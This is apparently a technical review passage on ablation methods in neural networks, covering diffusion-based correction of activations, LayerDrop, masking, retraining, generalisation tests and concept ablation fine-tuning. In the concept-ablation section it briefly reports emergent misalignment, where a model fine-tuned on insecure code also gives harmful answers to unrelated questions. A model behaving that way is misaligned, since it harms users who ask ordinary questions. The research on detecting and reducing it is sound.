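Projection corrects a state after the intervention has produced it. In the local version that Grant and colleagues describe, a researcher finds the natural states nearest to the intervened state *ĥ*, computes their mean *μ* and finds the few directions in which they mainly vary. If the columns of *Q* are those directions, the corrected state is

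$$\Pi(\hat{h}) = \mu + QQ^\top(\hat{h} - \mu)$$

Suppose the nearest natural states have a mean of (1, 0.3) and vary only in the second coordinate. The projection changes an intervened state of (1.2, 0.5) to (1, 0.5). It keeps the second coordinate, where the natural states vary, and resets the first to its mean.

Another version moves the state to the nearest point in the convex hull of the natural states, which contains every weighted average of them. This removes extreme values but leaves states that fall in gaps between natural ones unchanged, such as a 5 from a component that naturally outputs only 4 or 6.

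A generative model can learn the shape of the natural region without assuming that it is locally flat or has no gaps. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained diffusion models on one billion residual-stream activations, which they took from the middle layer of Llama models reading web text. A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, the researchers mix each activation *z*<sub>0</sub> with random Gaussian noise ε:

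$$z_t = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,\epsilon$$

The diffusion model receives the mixture and the value of *t*, and learns to estimate ε − *z*<sub>0</sub>. If the estimate were perfect, subtracting *t* times the estimate from *z<sub>t</sub>* would recover the clean activation. The estimate is imperfect, so the procedure removes the noise in many small steps and makes a new estimate at each one.

Luo and colleagues correct an unnatural activation by standardising it, mixing it half and half with noise, and then denoising it in 20 steps. After mixing, an entry that was 2 standard deviations above its mean becomes 1 plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The noise blurs whatever made the activation unusual, and denoising fills in detail typical of natural activations. Starting with more noise corrects the activation more strongly but erases more of its original content.

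They checked the diffusion models with the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of two sets of vectors.

| Activations compared with real ones | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Llama, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Another sample of real activations | 0.22 | 2.60 |
| Generated from pure noise | 0.53 | 5.93 |
| Rebuilt by a sparse autoencoder | 1.99 | 6.91 |

The left-hand column shows results for the largest of four diffusion models, and the smallest scored 0.68. These figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because random Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations would score almost as well. In Heimersheim's rotation experiment, GPT-2 responded quite differently to such vectors than to real activations.

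In a more demanding check, Luo and colleagues added noise to real activations of the larger Llama, denoised them and put them back into the model. Its loss rose by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for the sparse autoencoder's reconstructions. The same diffusion model also worked on the instruction-tuned version of that Llama, where the loss rose by 0.09. These results show that the procedure does little harm to natural states.

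The evidence on whether the method repairs unnatural activations comes from steering, in which a researcher adds a vector to the activations to push the output towards a concept. Strong steering makes text less fluent. In tests with sentiment, personality traits and 500 sparse-autoencoder features, correcting the steered activations made the text more fluent at the same concept strength, according to a language model that scored fluency and concept strength. For example, steering towards scientific testing made Llama repeat a phrase about determining a method, but with the correction it wrote an ordinary sentence. Lesioned models often fall into similar loops, so unfamiliar activations could be one cause, although intact base models loop too.

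The study reports no results on ablation, and correcting an ablated state may undo the ablation. In the earlier example, the only natural states of the two activations are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Zeroing the second activation in (1, 1) gives (1, 0), whose nearest natural state is (1, 1), so a good correction would restore exactly what the ablation removed. In general, if the missing value can be inferred from the rest of the residual stream, no state can be both natural and ablated. A researcher who corrects the state then learns what the model does in a nearby natural state, which may not answer the question about the component.

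The benefit in the sentiment tests was also greatest when the steering vector was longer than a typical activation, but removing a single head usually changes the residual stream far less than that. The main diffusion models each cover one layer and treat every token separately, so they can't detect an unnatural combination of states at two positions. A weight mask alters every position, so it could produce many such combinations.

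Training took at most 5.6 days on one graphics processor, but the diffusion model for the larger Llama has 3.4 billion parameters. Luo and colleagues suggest that activations might be flagged as unusual if the diffusion model denoises them poorly. This use would suit ablation better, because it would measure how far an ablated state departs from those seen in training without altering it.

### Training under random removal

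Another approach is to include ablated states in training, as counterfactual training does with texts that have missing words. Dropout removes random activations during training, and DropConnect removes random weights. DropConnect, as described in *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout* (Fan, Grave and Joulin, 2019), uses the same kind of mask as Roll and colleagues' lesions, but it draws many masks while the weights can still adjust. Roll and colleagues apply a single mask to a finished model.

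Stochastic depth, which Gao Huang and colleagues introduced in 2016 to speed up the training of very deep image networks, skips whole layers at random. Fan and colleagues adapted the idea to transformers so that they could remove layers after training. They require the mask *M* to have the same value for every weight in a chosen group *G*:

$$M_i = M_j \quad \text{for all } i, j \in G$$

"Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout" randomly drops groups of weights during training. A group could be an attention head, a feed-forward matrix or a whole layer. Dropping whole layers is called LayerDrop, and the paper used a drop rate of 0.2.

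With 16 layers that drop out independently at this rate, 12.8 are present on average. All 16 are present in only 2.8% of draws, and exactly one is missing in 11%. A given arrangement with every second layer missing occurs about once in 2.3 million draws. Yet Fan and colleagues found that removing every second layer worked surprisingly well. Training can hardly have covered every arrangement, so the model must have learned something about missing layers in general.

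In tests on language modelling, translation and summarisation, Fan and colleagues removed layers from a model trained with LayerDrop, which randomly skips layers during training, and did no further training. The shortened models outperformed small models trained from scratch across a range of depths, while removing layers from a standard model gave poor results. But some models can tolerate losing a layer without being trained for it. Pythia models, trained without dropout, lost little accuracy when Lad and colleagues deleted a single middle layer.

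LayerDrop also improved the intact models. The perplexity of a 16-layer language model fell from 18.7 to 18.3, and a translation model's score rose from 29.3 to 29.6 BLEU. A translation model with twelve encoder layers reached 30.2 BLEU with LayerDrop, while the same model without it failed to train. Fan and colleagues attribute the gains partly to reduced overfitting, which was a problem for deep models on their language-modelling dataset of 100 million tokens.

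Current language models usually see each text only once during training. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, note that such training causes little overfitting and that developers of large models generally don't use dropout. They trained BERT and two Pythia models, with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, at several dropout levels. The models did better without dropout on language modelling, grammar, question answering and inference between sentences. Using dropout only early in training was also worse than not using it at all.

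Most large models have therefore not been trained with parts missing, and training them that way would probably reduce their accuracy somewhat. It would also require training a new model from scratch, which is not an option for a researcher who wants to study an existing one.

Although training with dropout makes ablated states less unusual for the model, it also makes ablation results harder to interpret, because it may strengthen self-repair. Fan and colleagues drop groups of weights to induce redundancy between groups. Removing one layer may then have little effect because other layers have learned to replace it, even if the layer does a lot in the intact model. Liu and colleagues found that a gradient-based method for editing facts worked better on models trained without dropout, while a method that edits internal representations worked equally well on both. This may be because dropout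 spreads information over more weights, which would also make single ablations look less harmful.

### Masks that stay fixed and masks that change

Whether the removed parts stay the same during training also matters. Choenni, Garrette and Shutova (2022), in *Data-Efficient Cross-Lingual Transfer with Language-Specific Subnetworks*, fine-tuned a multilingual version of BERT to identify the grammatical relations between words. The model has 144 attention heads, and each of the seven training languages had its own mask that disabled some of them. The researchers chose the masks by estimating each head's importance and, as a control, also drew masks at random.

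Fixed random masks lowered performance on the training languages by about 5% compared with the chosen masks, and disabling more heads lowered it further. Another control started with random masks and changed them during training. After each step, the procedure updated a learned score for every head and disabled the 28 with the lowest scores. Average performance on the test languages fell by about 10%. Choenni and colleagues suggest that a model can reorganise itself around any fixed mask, but not around one that keeps changing.

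Their own results limit this explanation. When the changing masks started from the chosen heads, the average score on 86 test sets was 39.0, compared with 37.6 for a model without masks and 40.4 with fixed masks. So changing masks did serious damage only when they started from other heads. The figures of 5% and 10% also come from different sets of languages. LayerDrop changes its mask constantly and still produces a model that works. However, it draws masks from the same distribution throughout a long training run, while the cross-lingual masks drifted during only 1,000 steps of fine-tuning.

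A model trained with one fixed mask learns to work with that mask, but this is little evidence of how it would behave under others. Training with changing masks can make a model more generally tolerant of ablation, though it never settles into working with any one mask. If components are randomly ablated only after ordinary training, the model gains neither kind of tolerance because it has had no chance to adapt.

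### Retraining after removal

Retraining lets the remaining parts adapt to one particular removal. Choenni and colleagues' work with fixed masks shows how complete this adaptation can be. For each language, they fine-tuned a model and removed attention heads until its performance fell to 95% of the original. They repeated this four times and kept every head that survived at least once. They then fine-tuned the multilingual model using the heads kept for each language. Scores are the percentage of words with the correct grammatical relation.

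| Language | Heads disabled, of 144 | Fine-tuned with all heads | Fine-tuned with heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 13 | 68.6 | 72.9 |
| Czech | 13 | 75.4 | 81.2 |
| Hindi | 21 | 74.4 | 77.2 |
| Italian | 23 | 85.0 | 87.7 |
| Norwegian | 24 | 73.2 | 79.8 |
| Russian | 27 | 79.5 | 81.6 |
| Estonian | 37 | 65.4 | 69.2 |

Every language did better with some heads disabled. Part of the gain came from reduced interference, since training on one language overwrites less of what the model has learned from the others when their masks differ. To separate the causes, the researchers disabled 13 heads for Czech alone, which still raised its score to 79.5. Both models were compared after fine-tuning, and the second had learned to parse Czech without those heads, so its higher score doesn't show that they were useless or harmful for Czech in the first model.

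A small example shows why recovery can't settle the matter. Suppose two activations *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub> are always equal, and a later unit should output twice their value. The original network has learned

$$y = 2h_1 + 0h_2$$

Removing *h*<sub>1</sub> reduces the output to zero, so the original network depends on it entirely. Retraining then raises the weight on *h*<sub>2</sub> from 0 to 2, which fully restores performance. The recovery shows that *h*<sub>2</sub> carried the same information, but not whether the original network used *h*<sub>1</sub>.

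Adaptation also helps explain why Voita and colleagues could remove many more heads from their translation model, which kept training during the removal, than Michel and colleagues could from theirs. It would also explain why Hinostroza and colleagues found that the choice of layers hardly mattered after brief retraining, since a random quarter of the layers is unlikely to include only unused ones.

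A failure to recover is more informative, though it depends on how long the retraining lasted and what data it used. If performance stays low after extensive retraining, the removed part probably held information or capacity that the rest could not replace. Retraining therefore tests whether the remaining network can do the task, which is what matters to someone who wants a smaller model. It takes far less compute than training from scratch, but every ablation needs its own run.

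The choice of retraining data could help distinguish adjustment from relearning. A researcher might first retrain the ablated model on text unrelated to the task. If the lost ability returned, the remaining parts probably still had it and only needed to adjust to the unfamiliar state. If it returned only after training on examples of the task, the model may have learned it again. Neither outcome would be conclusive, since general text can contain traces of most tasks.

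### Checks for an ablation study

How many checks a study needs depends on its claim. A study that reports only how an ablated model behaves needs several random draws and a fair comparison, but one that claims to show what a component does in the intact model is open to all of the failures below.

| Check | Failure it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the ablation with zero, a mean and a value from a matched prompt | Damage caused by the choice of replacement value | Damage common to all three |
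| Remove random parts of the same size at similar depths, in several draws | An effect of the amount or depth of damage, or of one unusual draw | Differences in how unfamiliar the resulting states are |
| Compare the ablated residual stream with natural states held out for the purpose | Large departures from natural states | Departures that the chosen distance ignores |
| Clamp later neurons to their natural ranges | Hidden pathways that work through extreme values | Unnatural combinations of normal values |
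| Hold later heads and the normalisation scale at their intact values | Self-repair that hides a component's contribution | Backups that the researcher did not hold |
| Repeat the test in varied contexts | Dormant changes in behaviour | Contexts that nobody tried |
| Measure performance on unrelated tasks | General disruption | Unfamiliar states that arise only on the affected task |
| After correcting a state, train a simple classifier to look for the removed information | A correction that undoes the ablation | Information in a form the classifier can't read |
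| Retrain after a random removal of the same size | Recovery mistaken for proof that a part was idle | Parts whose work is easy to relearn |

Grant and colleagues also suggest auditing which ReLU units an intervention switches on, since a unit that is inactive on all natural inputs should stay inactive. SwiGLU neurons are seldom exactly zero, so an audit of most current models has to compare each neuron's activation with its normal range. That range should come from varied text. If it comes only from the experiment's prompts, activation that is normal on other text may look like a hidden pathway.

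## How ablation affects generalisation

An ablated model may still do well on familiar inputs but fail on unfamiliar ones. A component's measured importance may also vary between datasets. Ablating a component during training, instead of afterwards, can change which rule the model learns from the same examples. In each case, a change in behaviour could come from the loss of a mechanism or from an unfamiliar internal state, and telling which requires different controls.

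### Subnetworks that differ only on new inputs

A model that judges whether one sentence follows from another can get most examples right by answering yes when the sentences share most of their words. This shortcut fails on "The doctor advised the president" and "The president advised the doctor". In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI, a large dataset for this task, and tested it on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that expose such shortcuts. They also fine-tuned BERT on QQP, where the task is to judge whether two questions mean the same thing, and tested it on PAWS-QQP, which includes pairs like "How is Perth better than Melbourne?" and "How is Melbourne better than Perth?"

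Bhaskar and colleagues then searched for subnetworks, subsets of BERT's attention heads and feed-forward blocks that reproduce the full model's predictions. Each component has a mask value, which is 1 if the component is kept and 0 if it is replaced by its average output over the training data. Gradient descent can't adjust a value that can only be 0 or 1, so the search let the values vary in between and rounded them at the end. It kept the KL divergence from the full model's predictions small, while a penalty pushed the share of ablated components towards a target. BERT's weights stayed fixed. The search was run with 12 random seeds for each target, and it never ablated a feed-forward block.

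With half the components removed, all 12 subnetworks stayed within 3% of the full model's accuracy on MNLI. On HANS pairs such as "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The actor ran", their accuracy ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%. The subnetwork that scored 50.2% on these pairs scored 19.5% on the doctor-and-president kind, while another scored 18.0% on the first kind and 41.4% on the second. With 70% of the components removed, accuracy on MNLI was still 74–76%, but almost every subnetwork followed the shortcut on almost every kind of HANS pair. The results for QQP were similar.

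The full model got only 33.0% of the "if" pairs right, and one subnetwork beat it by 17 points. The subnetwork may have scored higher without handling grammar any better. The correct answer to all these pairs is that the second sentence doesn't follow from the first, so a subnetwork that was just more likely to answer no than the full model would also score higher. HANS also contains pairs where the shortcut gives the right answer, and a drop in accuracy on those would reveal such a shift.

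### The heads that all the subnetworks share

BERT's accuracy on MNLI levelled off early in fine-tuning, while its accuracy on HANS rose much later. Some small networks trained on artificial tasks show a similar delay. Other researchers have explained this delay as a competition between subnetworks, in which a compact one that has learned the general rule eventually displaces a larger one that memorised the examples.

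In BERT, by contrast, Bhaskar and colleagues found nine attention heads that appeared in every MNLI subnetwork, including those that didn't generalise at all. The same nine were already present just before the model began to generalise. As the model's accuracy on HANS rose, it took a larger subnetwork to match the full model on that dataset. This growth is stronger evidence against competition between separate subnetworks than the shared heads are, because every search used the same objective on the same model and so could have missed a separate solution.

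Four of the nine heads attend mainly between words that occur in both sentences, as the shortcut requires. If they were used only for the shortcut, ablating them should have made the model rely on it less. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Heads ablated | MNLI | Subject and object swapped | Clause after "if" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 | 86.7 | 33.0 |
| Average head outside the nine | 83.2 | 86.2 | 33.5 |
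| Layer 4, head 0 | 82.9 | 45.4 | 21.2 |
| Layer 10, head 10 | 81.5 | 84.7 | 41.1 |
| Layer 2, head 5; layer 3, head 7; layer 4, head 0 | 80.4 | 3.6 | 20.1 |

Ablating one head nearly halved accuracy on the swapped pairs and hardly affected MNLI. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that other heads use the word-overlap signal to detect when it is misleading, so removing the "heuristic" heads also removes the correction. The second row is a good control for the number of heads removed. Bhaskar and colleagues also say that ablating the three heads together has a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. That is true of the swapped pairs (83.1 points against 75.8) but not of the "if" pairs (12.9 against 21.1).

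The replacement values complicate the comparison between datasets because they are averages from the training data. HANS consists of simple template sentences, so a head's average output on MNLI may be a poor substitute there. The search also required the masks to work with these averages only on familiar text. Recomputing the averages on HANS, with the same heads ablated, would show how much of the failure comes from this mismatch. Bhaskar and colleagues saw similar results in RoBERTa and GPT-2, but they caution that models with seven billion parameters or more may generalise through a different mechanism.

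### Facts disappear before the use of a prompt

Pruning a larger model can instead remove what it stored in training while preserving its ability to handle new information. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) pruned six models with up to 33 billion parameters. Their main method, SparseGPT, removes the weights that least affect a layer's output and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate. The table shows how many weights the researchers could remove before accuracy, averaged over four models, fell by more than 5% of its original value.

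| Task | Weights removed |
|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA), no supporting text | 30% |
| Web questions, no supporting text | 40% |
| Trivia questions with supporting text | 50% |
| Search-engine questions with supporting text | 60% |
| Questions with a text that contradicts the known answer | 70% |
| Learning a linear rule from 32 examples in the prompt | 60% |
| Learning a small neural network's rule from examples | 60% |
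| Learning a decision tree from examples | 70% |

In the last three tasks, Jin and colleagues generated a random rule for each prompt, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers. They also made the linear task harder, in case the original was too easy to reveal damage, and the models still tolerated heavy pruning. With the contradictory texts, pruning raised the accuracy of one 30-billion-parameter model by 9.7%, perhaps because its weaker recall interfered less with its use of the text.

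Jin and colleagues also compared ordinary models of different sizes. Going from the 30-billion-parameter OPT model to the 13-billion one lowered accuracy by more than 5% on questions without supporting text. With supporting text, even a 6.7-billion-parameter model stayed within that 5% limit. These smaller models had not been ablated, so ablation can't have put them in an unfamiliar state. Reduced capacity is therefore a plausible explanation for the pruned models' errors too, although two models can fail at the same task for different reasons.

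In another test, they pruned either the feed-forward or the attention blocks in a 13-billion-parameter Llama model. Removing 60% of the feed-forward weights reduced recall of facts by 14% more than removing 60% of the attention weights, but the two had similar effects on learning the linear rule. The feed-forward blocks in this model have about twice as many weights as the attention blocks, but that alone wouldn't explain why the effects differed only for recall.

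Later work tried to target memorised content directly. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Jack Merullo and colleagues (2025) removed directions in weight space along which the average loss hardly curves. They reasoned that many texts depend on the high-curvature directions, while a direction that serves one memorised passage barely affects the average. The edited models recited much less memorised text. They also became worse at recalling facts and at arithmetic, but largely kept their ability to reason logically and answer questions from a supplied text. The method therefore doesn't cleanly separate memory from skills such as arithmetic.

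These results are consistent with those from BERT. A language model uses information in its prompt on nearly every text, so a pruning method that preserves ordinary outputs will tend to preserve that ability. The correction that BERT needs for HANS matters on few MNLI examples, so a search that only has to match the model on MNLI can discard it. How much a behaviour matters on the data that guide the pruning may predict its survival better than whether it counts as generalisation.

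### Simplifications that work only on familiar data

The same problem affects claims about what a model ignores. To study an attention head, researchers often look only at the few directions in which its queries and keys vary most. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) projects the queries and keys onto those directions, which sets their components in all other directions to zero, and compares the simplified model with the original.

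The main experiments used two-layer transformers that complete strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The directions came from 1,000 training strings. With only four directions left in the second layer's head, the simplified model made almost the same predictions as the original on strings with familiar bracket patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. With eight directions, the simplified model still did badly on strings nested 11 or 12 deep, some of which the original could handle.

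A small example shows how a projection can be perfect on one dataset and wrong on another. Suppose a key has two entries, and a later computation uses

$$y = k_1 + 20k_2$$

In training, the key is always (10, 1) or (−10, −1), so *y* is 30 or −30. These keys lie on a single line, so projecting onto that line doesn't change them. Suppose a new input produces the key (10, −1), for which *y* is −10. The projection turns this key into about (9.8, 0.98), which gives 29.4. The answer has the wrong sign, even though the projected key is much closer to the training keys than the original was. The failure comes entirely from lost information, so a measure of distance from natural states would not detect it.

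In this example, the lost entry never varied independently in training. A feature can also be lost if it varies independently but too weakly to be among the main directions of variation. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) shows this in a small network that had learned one easy feature and one hard one. Keeping two principal components, the directions of greatest variation, preserved perfect accuracy on the easy feature. Accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance unless at least four were kept.

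Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in four-layer models trained to predict the next character of Java code. Models with simplified attention heads matched the original less closely on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest for a head that appears to copy earlier text. With 16 of that head's 64 directions kept, the model agreed with the original on 75% of repeated words in Java but on as few as 61% in one of the other languages. There was no such gap on Java functions with deeper nesting than those in training.

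A simplified model can also generalise better than the original. When Friedman and colleagues made the second layer of the bracket model attend only to the highest-scoring position, accuracy on deep nesting rose slightly. The simplified model matched the original's behaviour on all other test sets. A researcher who studied only the simplified model would have overestimated the original's accuracy on deep nesting.

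One way to diagnose these failures is to derive the directions again with some of the new inputs included. If agreement with the original returns at the same number of directions, the first set missed something that shows up only on the new inputs. If agreement returns only with many more directions, the head uses more information on these inputs than the simplification allows.

### Heads that signal a rule and oppose it

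In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's attention on familiar data can predict its behaviour on new data. They trained 270 small transformers to label bracket strings as valid or invalid. Each training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, or had neither property, so either rule would label them correctly. A string such as "))((" has equal numbers but isn't properly nested, so a model's answers to strings like this show which rule it follows. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings, but on the new ones some almost always answered "valid" and others almost always "invalid".

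A position in a string violates nesting if more brackets have closed than opened by that point. Li and colleagues looked for heads whose attention separates violating positions from the rest on at least 80% of relevant strings. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head on familiar strings mostly followed the nesting rule on new ones. About a third of the models that followed the rule had no such head.

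Most of these heads belong to one of two types. Violation-detecting heads always attend more to the violating positions. Sign-matching heads do so only if the string ends with a surplus of closing brackets, and otherwise attend more to the other positions. Li and colleagues ablated the heads by making every head in a model attend equally to all available positions. Models with violation-detecting heads then followed the nesting rule less often, as expected, but models with sign-matching heads followed it more often. Sign-matching heads indicate that a model has learned to check nesting, but they interfere with this check.

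Giving each head its average attention pattern over the new strings produced the same reversal, so the replacement value doesn't explain it. Ablating one head at a time also produced the reversal, though with smaller effects. Under the nesting rule, every new string is invalid, so a general shift towards answering "invalid" could have raised the scores. But any such shift must have been too small to affect most familiar strings, because half of them are valid and accuracy on them fell by only 0.6 percentage points on average.

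The reversal depends on how the heads are sorted. It appeared when Li and colleagues classified heads by their attention on the new strings. When they used attention on familiar strings instead, ablating either type tended to lower accuracy on the new ones. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently favoured violations on the new strings, so a head's type on familiar strings does not always carry over to new ones.

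Across models, the ablation's effect on familiar strings was only weakly correlated with its effect on new ones (0.24). This is partly because the effect on familiar strings barely varied, which limits how well it can predict anything else. The average loss was 0.6 points, or six of the 1,000 familiar strings in the test set. The large effects on new strings are more informative. Li and colleagues suggest that backup mechanisms compensate for the ablation on familiar strings but fail on new ones. Researchers could test this by running the two-stage ablation that Gong and colleagues used to find dormant backups on both kinds of string.

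Ablation on familiar data might also miss a mechanism. Of the 30 single-layer models trained without weight decay, 18 labelled the new strings by their first bracket alone. They can't have relied on this shortcut for familiar strings, since it mislabels half of the invalid ones. Li and colleagues think the shortcut is left over from early training and that the model suppresses it on familiar inputs. If so, ablating it would have no visible effect on familiar strings, even though it determines the model's answers on new ones.

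The reversal didn't occur in a second task. Li and colleagues studied 79 six-layer models that turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" The models could learn to move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary, which is the grammatical rule. Having heads that attend to the main auxiliary again predicted that a model would use the grammatical rule. Ablating these heads in the 59 models that had them, with either mean or uniform attention, changed how often the models applied that rule to new sentences by less than one percentage point on average. Li and colleagues therefore treat the bracket result as proof that such a reversal can happen, not that it generally does.

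### Ablating a concept during fine-tuning

In the experiments so far, ablation came after training. In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, Helena Casademunt and colleagues (2025) ablate during training to influence what the model learns. They address cases where a model could learn more than one lesson from the fine-tuning examples. One such case is emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns to write insecure code also starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions.

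The method begins with a search for directions in the model's activations that represent the unwanted concept. Principal components and sparse-autoencoder features provide candidates, and the researcher interprets them and selects the relevant ones. During fine-tuning, the method removes the part of each activation *h* that lies along such a direction *v*, which has length 1:

$$h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v$$

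If *v* is (0.6, 0.8) and *h* is (5, 0), then *v* · *h* is 3, and subtracting 3*v* from *h* leaves (3.2, −2.4), which has no component along *v*. The researcher removes the direction during fine-tuning, then tests the model without removing it.

The reason this can have a lasting effect is in the gradient. Training adjusts earlier layers according to how the loss ℒ responds to *h*, and with the projection in place this response is

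$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h} = (I - vv^\top)\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h'}$$

which is zero along *v*. Writing more of the unwanted concept can't lower the loss, so training has no direct reason to strengthen it and must fit the examples in some other way. The protection has gaps. Layers after the projection can write along *v* again, and the model may represent the same concept in other directions as well.

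Casademunt and colleagues applied the method to three fine-tuning tasks. In the emergent-misalignment task, it reduced harmful answers about tenfold without changing the training data or lowering performance on the training task. But it can only block a concept that the researcher has recognised and that one of the candidate directions represents. If the desired behaviour depends on the same direction, projecting that direction out will affect both.

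Ablation usually raises the concern that the model was not trained on ablated activations. Here the concern applies to the restored activations instead, because fine-tuning takes place entirely with the direction ablated. This matters less than it would for a network trained from scratch, because the weights start from a model that learned with the direction present. Two controls would still help. Testing the fine-tuned model with the direction still projected out would show whether restoring it changes the model's behaviour. Projecting out other directions with equally large variation during fine-tuning would show whether the benefit depends on the concept or on disturbing the training in general.

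Setting the component to zero can also affect what the model learns. If the model's activations normally average −3 along *v*, the projection raises them to 0 throughout fine-tuning, which shifts them towards the concept. The model may then learn to counteract a shift that disappears at test time. Replacing the component with its average of −3 would remove the variation without this shift, so comparing the two versions would separate the effect of the shift from that of removing the variation.

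### Random changes to every weight

Random damage to weights can occasionally improve a model on a given task. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added a small random number to every weight:

$$\theta' = \theta + \sigma\epsilon$$

θ is the list of trained weights, ε is a list of independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviation 1, and σ is the strength of the change, usually 0.005. The researchers altered Qwen2.5 models of different sizes in this way hundreds of times. In the model with half a billion parameters, none of 500 altered copies matched the original on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In the 32-billion-parameter model, 64% of copies matched or beat the original. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines numbers to reach a target, the share that matched or beat the original rose from 8% in the smaller model to 60% in the larger one.

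Adding Gaussian noise to the weights removes nothing, unlike the masks that Roll and colleagues used. A mask shrinks an output on average, whereas the noise leaves the average unchanged and adds a variance of σ²Σ *x<sub>i</sub>*², where the *x<sub>i</sub>* are the inputs. This variance doesn't depend on the weights. The changes can also differ greatly in size. For a matrix whose weights have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.02, noise with σ = 0.005 causes the same root-mean-square change as a mask that deletes about 6% of the weights. Roll and colleagues' mildest lesions deleted 25%.

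A share of 64% is also less striking given that about half of the altered copies would match or beat the original if changing the weights only altered a few answers at random. Larger models may simply be less sensitive to noise of this strength. But Gan and Isola also found that copies beating the original by set margins, such as five percentage points, were more common in larger models.

They describe the improved copies as specialists, because a change that helps with one task often hurts another. To measure this, they ranked 500 altered copies on each of seven tasks, including mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry, and calculated

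$$D = 1 - \text{average correlation between the rankings on two tasks}$$

*D* is 0 if every task ranks the copies in the same order and 1 if the rankings are unrelated. It rose with model size. But *D* would also be close to 1 if the copies' scores differed only by chance and none of them were specialists. Splitting each task's questions in half could rule this out, because real specialists should rank similarly on both halves of one task and differently on other tasks.

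Selecting copies on one set of questions and testing them on another gives better evidence that the differences are real. Gan and Isola's method, RandOpt, makes up to 5,000 altered copies, scores each on 200 training questions, keeps the best 50 and takes a majority vote of their answers. With the three-billion-parameter Qwen model, this method answered 86.7% of the GSM8K test questions correctly. Compared with the original model, 19.0% of the questions became correct only because the answer was now in the required format. Another 12.3% changed from wrong to right, and 0.7% changed from right to wrong.

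Most of the gain therefore came from formatting. Voting probably accounts for some of the rest, since it helps other methods too, raising the score of a half-billion-parameter model tuned with a different algorithm from 42.6% to 61.2%. Voting doesn't explain the whole effect, because the best single copy also beat the original model in several tests. A fairer baseline for the claim that altered copies reason better would be a vote among 50 answers from the unaltered three-billion-parameter model, marked by a checker that ignores format.

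Gan and Isola also looked for the cause in small networks that continue curves. Random changes produced a useful variety of continuations only if the network had trained on several kinds of curve. The changes barely affected the output of an untrained network, and a network trained only on straight lines had little room to improve. The specialists may therefore draw on behaviour the network has already learned, which fits the large share of gains that came from formatting.

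If a small random change can improve a large model on one task and harm it on another, an ablation that does the same isn't by itself evidence that the ablated part serves the second task. Ablation studies should therefore compare their results with those of random changes of the same size, spread over the same matrices. Gan and Isola tested adding noise to weights but not deleting them, so it remains open whether deletion produces specialists as readily.
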